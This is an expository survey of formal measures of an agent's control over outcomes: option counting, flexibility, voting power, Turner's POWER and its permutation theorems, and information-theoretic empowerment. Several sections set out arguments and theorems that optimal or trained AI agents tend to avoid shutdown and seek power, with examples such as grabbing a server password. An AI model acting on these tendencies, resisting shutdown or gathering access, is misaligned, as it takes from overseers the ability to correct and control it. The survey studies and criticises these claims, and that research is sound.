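# Measuring an AI agent's control over outcomes: option value, empowerment, neutral control and power indices

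## What it means to measure control

In economics and AI research, an agent is anything that chooses actions for their consequences, such as a shopper, a government, a voter or a computer program. Some actions get an agent what it wants straight away. Others, such as saving money, learning to drive or finding out a password, only widen the range of things it could get later. Measures of control are meant to quantify how much that range has widened, without using information about what the agent wants.

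An observer often has to measure an agent's control without knowing its goal, even though people usually judge an opportunity by what it is good for. Those who write a constitution, for example, cannot know how citizens will wish to vote in forty years. The problem is harder for someone watching an AI system. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticises the argument that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity, but he grants that complex systems are hard to interpret and that a system with bad goals may have an incentive to hide them. It may be easier to find out what the system can do now. The question is then whether one can put a number on what the system gains by, say, obtaining a password that opens a second server, without specifying its goal.

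### The vocabulary

A delivery robot has to leave a parcel in one of three rooms, A, B or C. An *outcome* is one of the mutually exclusive results the modeller has listed, such as "the parcel ends up in A". A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes. If the robot heads for A, but one time in ten the door is jammed and it goes to B instead, its action yields the lottery (0.9, 0.1, 0), where the numbers are the chances of A, B and C. A *menu* is the set of lotteries an agent can choose among. A robot with reliable keys to A and B has the menu {(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0)}, and a reliable key to C adds (0, 0, 1). In *Freedom and Voting Power* (2018), the economist Itai Sher uses menus of lotteries rather than outcomes because he wants to measure freedom when an agent's control is imperfect.

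A goal assigns each outcome a number, its utility. The value of a lottery under that goal is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. If room A has utility 1 and the other rooms have utility 0, the lottery with the jammed door has value 0.9.

The *convex hull* of a menu is the set of all lotteries the agent can produce by letting a random device choose from the menu. With keys to A and B, the agent can toss a coin to produce (0.5, 0.5, 0) or use another device to produce any other split between A and B, but it can't produce a lottery with a chance of C. The lotteries over three outcomes can be drawn as a triangle whose corners are the certain outcomes, and the hull of two lotteries is the line segment between them. The extra lotteries don't help an agent that maximises expected utility, because a weighted average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one.

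AI research often studies agents that act repeatedly, which requires a few more terms. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every state the agent may be in, such as "in the corridor, go to A; in A, stay." A *reward function* assigns each state a number, which the agent receives for every step it spends there, say 1 in room A and 0 elsewhere. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. *Discounted state visits* are the expected number of steps the agent spends in each state under a policy, with a step t moves ahead counted as γᵗ. If γ is ½ and the robot starts in the corridor, then moves to A and stays there forever, the corridor gets 1 discounted visit and room A gets ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

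The policy's total discounted reward is the sum of each state's reward times its discounted visits. A lottery's expected utility has the same form, with utilities in place of rewards and probabilities in place of visits. Dividing the visits by their total, here 2, gives (½, ½), which is formally a lottery over states. So an agent with a long future also has a menu, with one such distribution for each policy, and a measure that economists designed for a single choice can at least be applied to it.

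One can also mix two menus. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot gets keys to A and B (heads) or to A and C (tails), and suppose it plans beforehand what to do in either case. It has four plans:

- A on either result, which yields (1, 0, 0);
- A on heads and C on tails, which yields (½, 0, ½);
- B on heads and A on tails, which yields (½, ½, 0);
- B on heads and C on tails, which yields (0, ½, ½).

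Those four lotteries are the half-and-half mixture of the two menus. In general, if the agent will face menu M with probability λ and menu N otherwise, the mixture is

λM + (1 − λ)N = {λℓ + (1 − λ)ℓ′ : ℓ in M, ℓ′ in N}.

Sher considers a person who will go to prison abroad with some fixed probability and will otherwise become a citizen of the United States or Canada. Seen from today, her options are a mixture of a prisoner's and a citizen's.

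Judging a menu *ex ante* means judging it before knowing which goal the agent will have when it chooses, much as the robot makes its plan before the coin lands. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, describes this using two dates. At date 0, someone values the menu. At date 1, the goal becomes known and the agent picks the lottery that serves it best. A menu can be the right one to hold at date 0 even if it turns out to serve the agent's actual goal badly.

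### What "power" runs together

Everyday talk of power covers control over outcomes, power over other people, and the pursuit of either. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) distinguish the first two. They call an agent's influence on the outcomes that matter to her own life her freedom, and her influence on the outcomes that matter to others her power over them. A hermit who can choose among ten huts has freedom but no power over anyone. In other situations, the same choice gives an agent both. If two people pick in turn from two objects, the first person's choice determines which object she gets and which one is left for the other. Basteck and Lojkine show that under the classical rules for assigning objects, an agent's freedom and her power over the others are equal in quantity. A measure of control may therefore also measure power over others, but only because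 of how the situation is structured, which has to be checked in each case. Basteck and Lojkine also distinguish freedom and power from welfare, since the slave of a kind master may live well but control nothing.

Instrumental power-seeking means acting to gain control because control helps with some further goal. An agent can also gain control without doing anything, as an heir can. A measured gain in control is therefore at most part of the evidence for instrumental power-seeking, which also depends on what the agent did and why.

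The reason to expect such behaviour from many kinds of agent is called *instrumental convergence*. In a leading statement of the idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2012 that attaining certain things raises an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival and resources are the standard examples. Thorstad points out that this statement combines a claim about what is useful with a claim about what agents will do. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. A measure of control can support the claim about usefulness, but that alone does not show what agents will do.

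### Counting options

The oldest and simplest way to measure control without reference to a goal is to count the available options. Economists who study freedom of choice compare *opportunity sets*, the sets of options a person can choose from. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proves that counting options is the only way to rank these sets that satisfies three plausible axioms. First, any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since neither gives a choice. Second, a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone. Third, adding the same new option to two sets does not change how the two compare.

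Counting the options follows in two steps. {A} and {B} are equal, so {A, C} and {B, C} are equal too, and swapping one item at a time shows that any two sets of the same size are equal. {A, B} ranks above {A}, so {A, B, C} ranks above {A, C}, and in the same way every further option is a strict gain. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the resulting principle naive, but it is reasonable for options that are certain. If no outcome may be treated as mattering more than another, there is little else to compare besides the number of outcomes within reach.

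Opportunity sets assume certainty, so the option a person picks is the outcome she gets. Bervoets (2007), in *Freedom of Choice as Control over Outcomes*, points out that this assumption fails when other people also act, because she then picks a strategy and the outcome depends on their strategies too. He adds that having many possible outcomes contributes little to anyone's freedom if each is very unlikely.

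Counting options can miss a loss of control, as Sher's example of a shared bicycle shows. Suppose the owner of a bicycle can ride to ten places or stay at home, which makes eleven options. If the neighbours share the bicycle and it is out one time in three, each trip becomes a lottery with a ⅔ chance of getting there and a ⅓ chance of being stuck at home. The owner can still choose to stay at home, so there are still eleven options. There are also eleven if the bicycle is out only one time in six. Sharing plainly reduces the owner's control, and reduces it less in the second case than in the first, but the number of options doesn't change.

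Counting options is an even worse measure of control in elections. Sher describes a voter, Ann, choosing between Clinton and Trump. Each vote gives her a lottery over winners, and Trump's chance is very slightly higher if she votes for him, say 50.01 per cent rather than 50.00. Someone with a switch that installs whichever candidate he likes also has two options, so counting ranks him and Ann equally. If Ann had a third ballot paper that put Trump's chance at 50.005 per cent, counting would rank her above the person with the switch. But she could already produce that lottery by tossing a coin to decide her vote, since it lies in the convex hull of the first two.

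Counting also ignores how far apart lotteries are, which is what matters. As Ann's two lotteries move closer together, the count stays at two until they coincide, then drops abruptly to one. A later paper, Sher (2020), *Neutral freedom and freedom as control*, contains a ranking that accounts for distance. Under this ranking, a menu of three lotteries allows less freedom than a menu of two whenever the hull of the three lies strictly inside the hull of the two.

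### Flexibility and votes

The second tradition concerns what a menu is worth to someone who will choose from it later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied preferences among sets of options in which a set is always at least as good as any of its subsets. A set can be worth more than its best member, and two sets combined can be strictly better than either one.

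Suppose the robot's owner must decide tonight which rooms to unlock, and will learn tomorrow whether the parcel belongs in A or in B, each with probability ½. A correct delivery is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Unlocking A alone is worth ½, and so is unlocking B alone. Unlocking both is worth 1. Unlocking C as well adds nothing, since no parcel will ever belong there. For uncertain goals in general, the value of a menu M at date 0 is

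V(M) = Σ p(u) · max{u·ℓ : ℓ in M},

where p(u) is the probability of having goal u and u·ℓ is the expected utility of lottery ℓ under that goal. Nearly identical lotteries cause no embarrassment here. Under any given goal they have nearly identical values, so holding both is worth hardly more than holding one.

Kreps wrote about sets of plain options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) used menus of lotteries instead, which allowed uniqueness results that Kreps's model could not give. Sher later built on its axioms. The paper also covers people who sometimes prefer fewer options, such as a dieter who might want cake off the menu. A measure of control has to set that case aside, because the dieter can choose the cake even if she would rather it weren't offered.

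The formula still depends on goals. It replaces one known goal with a list of possible goals and their probabilities, and somebody has to supply the probabilities. The key to C is worthless to the robot's owner, but to an owner with other expectations it might be worth more than all the others combined. The main issue dividing the measures descended from Kreps is whether any choice of p deserves to count as neutral.

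Researchers who study voting developed their own measure of control. In 1946, Lionel Penrose published what Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, believe to be the first properly scientific study of voting power. His measure amounts to the probability that a voter could reverse the result by reversing her own vote, assuming that all voters vote independently and at random. It doesn't depend on how many ballot papers a voter has. For example, from 1958 to 1972 Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union, but under the main voting rule that vote could never affect the outcome. In the language of menus, "yes" and "no" led Luxembourg to the same lottery.

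Elections have been translated into choices from a menu only fairly recently, so that a theory of menus can be applied to them. Basteck and Lojkine hold the other votes fixed, which gives a decisive voter the menu {Yes, No} and any other voter either {Yes} or {No}. Sher averages over what the others may do, so each possible ballot gives the voter one lottery over candidates, and the menu consists of these lotteries.

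### The positions

Alexander Turner and colleagues' POWER measures an agent's control in a given state as the best value it can achieve from there, averaged over many reward functions. Empowerment is defined without goals, as the amount of information the agent's actions can carry into what happens later. Sher defines control as whatever a lover of flexibility would value if she treated all outcomes alike before learning her goal, and he ranks one menu above another only where all such judges agree. Voting theorists in the tradition of Penrose and John Banzhaf, who rediscovered Penrose's idea in the 1960s, define control as the probability of making a difference. Sher proves that in a voting context his judges' consensus coincides with Banzhaf's index, which is a good part of the case for trying his measure elsewhere. Thorstad doubts that the usefulness of power, even where it has been proved,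 shows that AI systems will seek power at humanity's expense.

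## Averaging the best achievable value over many goals

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can still work out how well the agent would do at various goals. Money helps someone who wants to travel or to found a hospital, while handcuffs would make either harder. On philosophers' dispositional view, power is this ability to achieve a range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a numerical version, POWER, as the average of the best an agent can do under each of many reward functions.

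There is a strong case for averaging over many goals. If we worry that agents with all sorts of goals will want control, we should measure the kind of control that helps with all sorts of goals, and the average does this directly. The method also builds on optimal value, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards), so it applies to long sequences of actions as easily as to single choices.

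### The formula

For an agent in state s with discount factor γ,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

The modeller chooses a probability distribution over reward functions R, and E is the average over that distribution. V*(s) is the optimal value, the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect from s when the reward function is R. The best policy may differ for each R because, as in Kreps's formula for flexibility, the agent learns its goal before picking the best option for it.

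Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent collects whatever it does next. The discount weights on future steps add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 if γ is 0.9 and 99 if γ is 0.99. The total reward would therefore grow without limit as γ approached 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ divides out this sum, so POWER is the average reward per future step under the best plan for each goal, with earlier steps weighted more.

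Suppose the delivery robot is in a corridor with k rooms. It must enter one of them and can never leave again, which makes the rooms *absorbing* states. Suppose also that each room's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The robot enters the room with the highest reward and collects it at every later step, so V*(s) − R(s) is γ/(1 − γ) times that reward. The fraction cancels the multiplier, and POWER is the expected maximum of k draws. The chance that all k draws fall below x is xᵏ, so

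POWER = ∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

POWER is ½ with one room, ⅔ with two and ¾ with three, whatever the discount factor. Each additional room adds less than the one before. In general, POWER can't exceed the expected reward of the best state in the environment. An agent has that maximum if it can reach every state in one step and stay there.

POWER also depends on how much of the time an agent can keep an outcome. Suppose the robot in room A can stay there or move to room B, but must return to A after one step in B. It can be in B at most every other step. With independent uniform rewards, its POWER is (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. This is between the ½ for a robot locked in A and the ⅔ for a robot that can stay in either room.

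Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. This compares two actions rather than the agent's position before and after. The difference matters because a patient agent can't raise its POWER by a move it is certain to be able to make. If the robot can move from s to s′, then one of its plans at s is to go to s′ and act optimally from there. Hence

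POWER(s) ≥ (1 − γ) · E[R(s′)] + γ · POWER(s′),

and as γ approaches 1 the right-hand side becomes POWER(s′). The robot already had, at s, everything s′ would give it.

In the transcript of a talk by Turner (TurnTrout on LessWrong), Rob Miles raises the same difficulty by asking whether an agent in a box that can think of a good plan for getting out already has the power it would have outside. Turner agreed that this was the big issue with defining power by optimal value. An agent that foresees its future correctly doesn't expect to gain power, though it may gain some if, for instance, someone unexpectedly lets it out. So a system that can already get a password may have almost the same POWER before getting it as after. To detect power-seeking with this measure, an observer has to compare getting the password with what else the system could have done, such as permanently giving up the chance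 to get it.

### Swapping the rewards

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only possible goal is to be switched off, the "off" state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a result that holds for any starting distribution. They found one by permuting rewards, which means reassigning the same rewards among the states.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with Pac-Man. Suppose the player can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and these outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0 respectively. Dying is then optimal. But there are six ways to assign these utilities to the outcomes, and dying is optimal in only two. Swapping the utility of death with that of the cherry or the apple turns any goal that favours dying into one that favours staying alive.

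The general theorem concerns two actions, say going left and going right. Each makes a set of futures possible, where a future is a list of discounted state visits. The right-hand futures *contain a copy* of the left-hand ones if swapping some pairs of states turns every left-hand future into a right-hand one. Then, under conditions given below, going right is optimal for at least as many permutations of any reward function as going left is. The same comparison holds for POWER. Reward functions that make both directions equally good don't count for either.

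The proof pairs each reward function that favours left with one that favours right. Let left(R) and right(R) be the best values available by going left and right under reward function R, and let R′ be R after the swap.

- Suppose that left(R) > right(R).
- Then right(R′) ≥ left(R), since the right-hand side has a copy of every left-hand future and the swap has moved the rewards to that copy.
- Also right(R) ≥ left(R′). Each left-hand future is worth under R′ what its copy is worth under R, and the copy is on the right.
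- Putting these together, right(R′) ≥ left(R) > right(R) ≥ left(R′), so R′ favours right.

Swapping twice restores the original reward function, so two different reward functions that favour left can't both turn into the same one that favours right. At least as many permutations therefore favour right as favour left. If going right also offers a future outside the copy, and that future is the single best one for some goal, then strictly more permutations favour right for at least some reward functions.

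The argument applies to individual reward functions as well as to distributions, so it doesn't require uncertainty about the goal. When each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, swapping states leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged. There is then only one version to count, and the state with the larger set of futures has at least as much POWER.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and an optimal policy. For the claim about which action is optimal, the agent must also have no other route to the states beyond left and right, since the swap could otherwise change the value of a third action. The claim about POWER has the looser condition that going left must not lead back to the starting point. The symmetry must be exact, and Turner and colleagues admit that few environments meet this requirement.

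A further result comes from letting the discount factor γ approach 1, so that only long-run average reward matters. The comparison then depends only on where the agent can end up, such as a state it can stay in or a cycle it can repeat forever. If one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another set, and neither shares states with the remaining patterns that could be optimal, the agent tends to end up in the larger set.

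Shutdown is the main application. A switched-off robot stays in one state forever. Suppose it could instead come to rest in any of nine rooms, and that all ten states have different rewards. "Off" has the highest reward in a tenth of the ways to assign those rewards to the states, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other nine tenths. In Pac-Man, running into a nearby ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run patterns available. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are very different from the game's own score.

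The shutdown result is about the states an agent ends up in rather than those it passes through. A robot may well idle in the middle of a room for a while, even if few goals would have it stay on that exact spot forever. It avoids "off" altogether because it can't leave that state.

An action can also lead to a state with more POWER yet be optimal for fewer goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which, if rewards are independent and uniform, going north leads to a state with POWER ¾ and going north-east leads to one with POWER ⅔. Yet north-east is optimal with probability ⅔ and north with probability ⅓. North keeps every long-run option that north-east does and adds another, but it is a detour for an agent that doesn't want the extra one. POWER averages how much agents can get, so a large gain for a minority of goals can outweigh a small loss for the majority.

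### The choice of goals to average over

Suppose the robot can go left to room A or right to a corridor that leads to rooms B and C, with no way back in either case. With independent uniform rewards, left has POWER ½ and right has ⅔. Now suppose instead that exactly one room has reward 1 and the others have 0, and that the rewarded room is A with probability 0.8, B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.1. Left now has POWER 0.8 and right has 0.2. The theorem still holds, because moving the 0.8 to B or C gives right POWER 0.9 and left 0.1, so right has more POWER in two of the three versions of the distribution, though not in this robot's.

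At Turner's talk, a participant, habryka, objected that averaging over goals requires choosing how to weight them, and that power might appear only under very specific weights. For example, agents would seek shutdown if most of the sampled goals favoured being unable to do things. TurnTrout replied that one can draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, or use the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes as little as possible. For rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum-entropy distribution is the independent uniform distribution used above. With this distribution, POWER is neutral between states, so it is the verdict of one of Sher's neutral judges.

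But neutrality between states isn't enough to settle the ranking. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) shows this with an example of three rooms and two menus. The veto menu lets the robot rule out any one room, after which the other two are equally likely. The boost menu lets it raise the chance of any one room to 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others. Every row of the table is neutral between the three rooms.

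| Distribution of goals | Average value of veto menu | Average value of boost menu |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| One room worth 1, two worth 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Independent uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| Each independently worth 1 with chance 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.150 | 0.168 |

Tarsney uses the first two rows, with three or more outcomes. An agent that is easy to please mostly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good outcome. The last two rows follow from the same menus by direct calculation, and they weaken Turner's reply. In both, rewards are independent and follow the same distribution in every room, yet the ranking reverses. Anyone making Turner's reply therefore has to defend the uniform distribution itself, and not knowing an agent's goals is a weak reason to think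 they are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Neither menu contains a relabelled copy of the other, so the permutation argument can't rank them. Tarsney proves that such gaps are unavoidable, assuming only that the distribution of goals treats outcomes alike, excludes no region of possible utility functions and gives no weight to indifference between all outcomes. Under these assumptions, no complete ranking of situations can always indicate which of two an agent is more likely to choose.

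Even if a larger menu contains a relabelled copy of a smaller one, an agent may be no more likely to choose the larger menu. In another of Tarsney's examples, one path leads to the single lottery (½, ⅓, ⅙), and the other offers a choice between (⅓, ½, ⅙) and (⅙, ⅔, ⅙). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into (⅓, ½, ⅙), which is on the larger menu. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the single lottery, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the other path, so the two paths are equally likely. The agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger menu if the copy lies entirely in the interior of that menu's convex hull, because the menu then offers something better than the copy whichever outcomes the agent prefers.

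The choice of distribution over goals matters less when an agent's power is close to absolute. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty has the highest possible expected utility under every goal, so no distribution can rank another situation above that one. Tarsney points out that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. His result therefore weakens the argument less for an AI system with a good chance of taking over than for one that must compete with many others of similar strength.

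### Several agents

The best an agent can achieve often depends on what others do. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos defines a player's POWER as the best expected reward the player can get for each goal it might have, averaged over those goals, with the other players' strategies held fixed. On a team project, a member's POWER is highest if the others do whatever that member asks and lowest if they try to sabotage that member's work.

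Suppose two robots each press a left or a right button. One gets a reward of 1 if they press the same button, and the other gets 1 if they press different ones. If both always press left, each has POWER 1, since the loser could win by pressing right. If both press at random, neither can get more than ½ on average, so each has POWER ½. The rewards always add up to 1, but POWER adds up to 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

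Stavrianos proves that this holds generally in *constant-sum* games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total. Their POWER adds up to at least that total, because each player's best reply earns at least what the player actually earns, and the actual earnings add up to the total. The two are equal exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none could do better by changing strategy alone. As players improve, they make fewer mistakes that others could exploit, so the others' POWER falls.

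One agent's gain in power isn't always another's loss. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each can bring about any outcome, so all have absolute power at once. But Edouard Harris found more competition when he extended POWER to several agents in a number of reinforcement-learning environments. Even agents whose final goals didn't compete tended, on average, to compete over the states that were useful for reaching those goals. Harris limits this finding to the settings he and his collaborator examined.

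To measure a real agent's POWER under Stavrianos's definition, one has to know what the other players will actually do, a practical difficulty that a reader raised in the comments on the post. An AI system's POWER on a company network, for example, would depend on how the administrators respond to it, and would change if they became more careful.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal, so it can be absurdly high. In his talk, TurnTrout describes a person facing a dozen soldiers about to shoot. If some strange series of twitches would incapacitate anyone who saw it, an optimal policy would begin with those twitches, and the person would count as powerful. Everyone would likewise count as able to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket.

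Turner and colleagues' remedy is to replace the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows of. In their example, an agent first chooses between two junctions. From the left junction, half of an astronomically large number of actions lead to one end state and half to another. From the right junction, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. If rewards are independent and uniform, an optimal agent has POWER ⅔ at the left junction and ¾ at the right. An agent learning by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it effectively has ⅔ on the left and only ½ on the right. Taking the agent's knowledge into account therefore reverses the ranking, but it requires an estimate of what the agent can discover, and TurnTrout said he had no clean way to get one.

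The permutation argument doesn't require optimality. Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes some input, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. Suppose that whenever an input makes the procedure choose death, n permutations of that input would make it choose survival, and that these permuted inputs are all different, even when they come from different starting inputs. They call such a procedure *retargetable* and prove that at least n times as many permutations lead to survival as to death. An agent that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1 satisfies the condition, although it optimises nothing. An agent that always dies doesn't satisfy it, because no input makes it choose survival.

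A training process can be retargetable too. Its input is the reward function, and its output is the trained agent's behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, since a useful method can produce agents for many tasks. They also warn that a trained agent needn't pursue the reward it was trained on. Turner later wrote, in a note on his own copy of Stavrianos's post, that reward signals often act less like incentives than like a learning rate for each piece of data, shaping the circuits inside the system.

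Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to take training into account by counting only goals that fit the agent's behaviour during training. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goal of an agent that learned to reach it could be either the coin or the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down and can reach only states it never saw in training. Because those states played no part in training, the goal still fits the agent's past behaviour if their rewards are swapped.

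In their model, the shutdown state gives its reward once, while the agent can return to certain other states repeatedly. If shutdown is optimal, it must have a higher reward than any of those states, provided that γ is high enough and rewards aren't negative. Swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can revisit makes avoiding shutdown optimal. With n such states there are n different swaps, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, ignoring ties, or at least 90 per cent when n = 9.

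The 90 per cent is a share of goals, and treating it as a probability assumes that training is equally likely to produce each goal. Training might favour simple goals, or goals that resemble what the developers intended. Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption of equal likelihood, and the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all, among those they would like later work to relax or test.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, reports that power-seeking has now been proved or measured for optimal policies under symmetry, for learned goals under training-compatibility assumptions, and for reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. It adds that the theorems describe tendencies across many goals, not facts about any fixed agent. This limitation is also central to Thorstad's criticism of the theorems.

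## Empowerment, or how much information actions carry

POWER requires the modeller to choose a distribution of goals, and that choice can change which of two situations ranks higher. Empowerment doesn't use goals. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed treating an agent's actions as signals it sends into the world and its later observations as signals it receives. By this measure, an agent has more control when its actions do more to determine what it later observes.

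They wanted a quantity that any organism would benefit from increasing. Sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person, and they argued that all three bring more options. In the board game Othello, a player with more available moves is also better off on average. But counting moves isn't enough, because several moves can have the same result and one move can have several possible results. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication channels, can account for both.

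Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in the survey *Empowerment*, stress that the measure needs no task or reward. It requires only knowledge of what the agent's actions do from its current state, and it is measured in bits for both a bacterium and a robot. A switched-off robot cannot influence anything it perceives, so it has zero empowerment, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown.

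### From uncertainty to capacity

The *entropy* of an uncertain result S is a measure of how uncertain it is:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) · log₂ p(s),

where p(s) is the probability of result s. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely rooms have 2 bits, and a certain result has 0.

Suppose someone is guessing where a robot will end up. H(S) is the uncertainty before learning which action the robot took, and H(S|A) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the *mutual information* between action and result:

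I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

It is zero if the actions make no difference. It is also zero if the robot always takes the same action, because the guesser then learns nothing from being told the action.

Mutual information therefore depends on how often the agent takes each action. *Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any set of frequencies could produce. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's next n actions to what it observes after the last of them:

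E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S′),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions of action sequences. The agent doesn't have to behave in the maximising way, since empowerment concerns what it could do.

If the agent can choose among k outcomes and each action's result is certain, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the outcome. The mutual information is then H(S′), which is largest when all k outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ k bits. A delivery robot with keys to one, two or four rooms has 0, 1 or 2 bits of empowerment, and a second key to the same room adds nothing. When results are certain, empowerment and a count of the available outcomes rank situations the same way.

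Now take a light switch that works with probability ¾ in each direction and otherwise does the opposite. If the agent chooses "on" and "off" equally often, the light is on half the time, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the agent's choice leaves

¾ · log₂(4/3) + ¼ · log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits,

so the mutual information is about 0.19 bits. The two directions are symmetrical, so no other frequencies do better, and 0.19 bits is the switch's empowerment. A perfect switch has 1 bit. The faulty one gives the agent the light it wants three times in four but has less than a fifth of the empowerment.

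That low figure makes sense for communication. Capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit messages reliably, and a thousand flips of this switch could carry nearly 190 reliable bits with a suitable code that spreads each message over many flips. An agent that wants the light on now has only one flip, so it can't use such a code. Capacity is therefore harder to justify as a measure of control when an agent makes one choice with an uncertain outcome than when outcomes are certain.

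Equal frequencies aren't always the best. Suppose "off" always works and "on" works half the time. Choosing them equally often yields 0.311 bits, but choosing "on" only two fifths of the time yields 0.322, the maximum. Researchers usually find such frequencies with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from equal frequencies and gives each action a score for how much its results differ from the average results:

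d(a) = Σ p(s|a) · log₂[p(s|a)/p(s)].

The algorithm multiplies each action's frequency by 2 to the power of its score, rescales the frequencies so they add up to 1, and repeats. In the example, "off" first scores 0.415 and "on" 0.208, so the frequency of "on" falls from 0.5 to about 0.46. It converges to 0.4, where both actions score 0.322. This switch gives the agent more empowerment than the previous one, although both let the agent change the chance of light by one half. Empowerment therefore conflicts with the independence axiom.

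### What the agent can do, see and know

The probabilities p(s|a) have to describe what the actions cause. If a robot closes its hatch whenever the barometer falls, a closed hatch predicts rain, but the robot doesn't control the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore use the probabilities that would hold if someone set the action independently of the circumstances.

The modeller also has to choose the horizon n. In the maze that researchers first used to illustrate empowerment, an agent can move in four directions or stay put. For n = 5, it has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible action sequences, but on an open floor they lead to only 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. Walls reduce the number of squares it can reach.

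Changing the horizon can reverse the ranking of two positions. A robot standing next to three cupboards has more one-step empowerment than a robot whose only exit leads to a hall with a hundred rooms, but the second robot has more two-step empowerment. With a very long horizon, every position in a small connected maze has the same empowerment, because the agent can reach any position from any other and wait there.

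The standard formula uses only the observation at the end of the horizon. The robot that can visit room B but must return to room A after one step can arrange to be in either room at any later moment, so it has 1 bit, the same as a robot that can stay in B. POWER distinguishes the two because it counts every step. Klyubin and colleagues allow the modeller to replace the final observation with the whole sequence of observations, which would also distinguish them.

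Empowerment defines the results of an action by what the agent itself perceives. Turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right only if the agent feels or sees its hands. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect. This definition suits a biologist who wants to explain why animals in permanent darkness lose their eyes, but it suits a safety monitor less well. A program that can delete files on a distant server has no empowerment over those files if it never learns whether it succeeded. The monitor can avoid this problem by using states of the world in place of the agent's observations.

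Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows. Suppose a lamp shows which of two buttons opens the left door and which opens the right, and the assignment is random each time. An agent that can't see the lamp has no control over which door opens, so it has 0 bits of empowerment. An agent that sees the lamp before choosing has 1 bit. Salge and colleagues state the general rule that average empowerment never falls when the agent can distinguish more of the circumstances that affect what its actions do.

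Most calculations also assume that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. If the lamp lights up only after the first of two steps, the agent can't use it to choose the second. Salge and colleagues expect this to make little difference in most settings, but they cite an example in which feedback increases empowerment.

### Approximations

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. The maze agent has almost ten million ten-step sequences, and the algorithm needs the probability of each result for every sequence. In continuous spaces the sums become integrals that are hard to evaluate. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes exact computation as generally intractable in large state spaces.

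Exact calculation is still possible in small problems. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for an agent that sees only part of its environment. The algorithm solves each state separately, because a state's empowerment, unlike its optimal value, doesn't depend on the values of neighbouring states.

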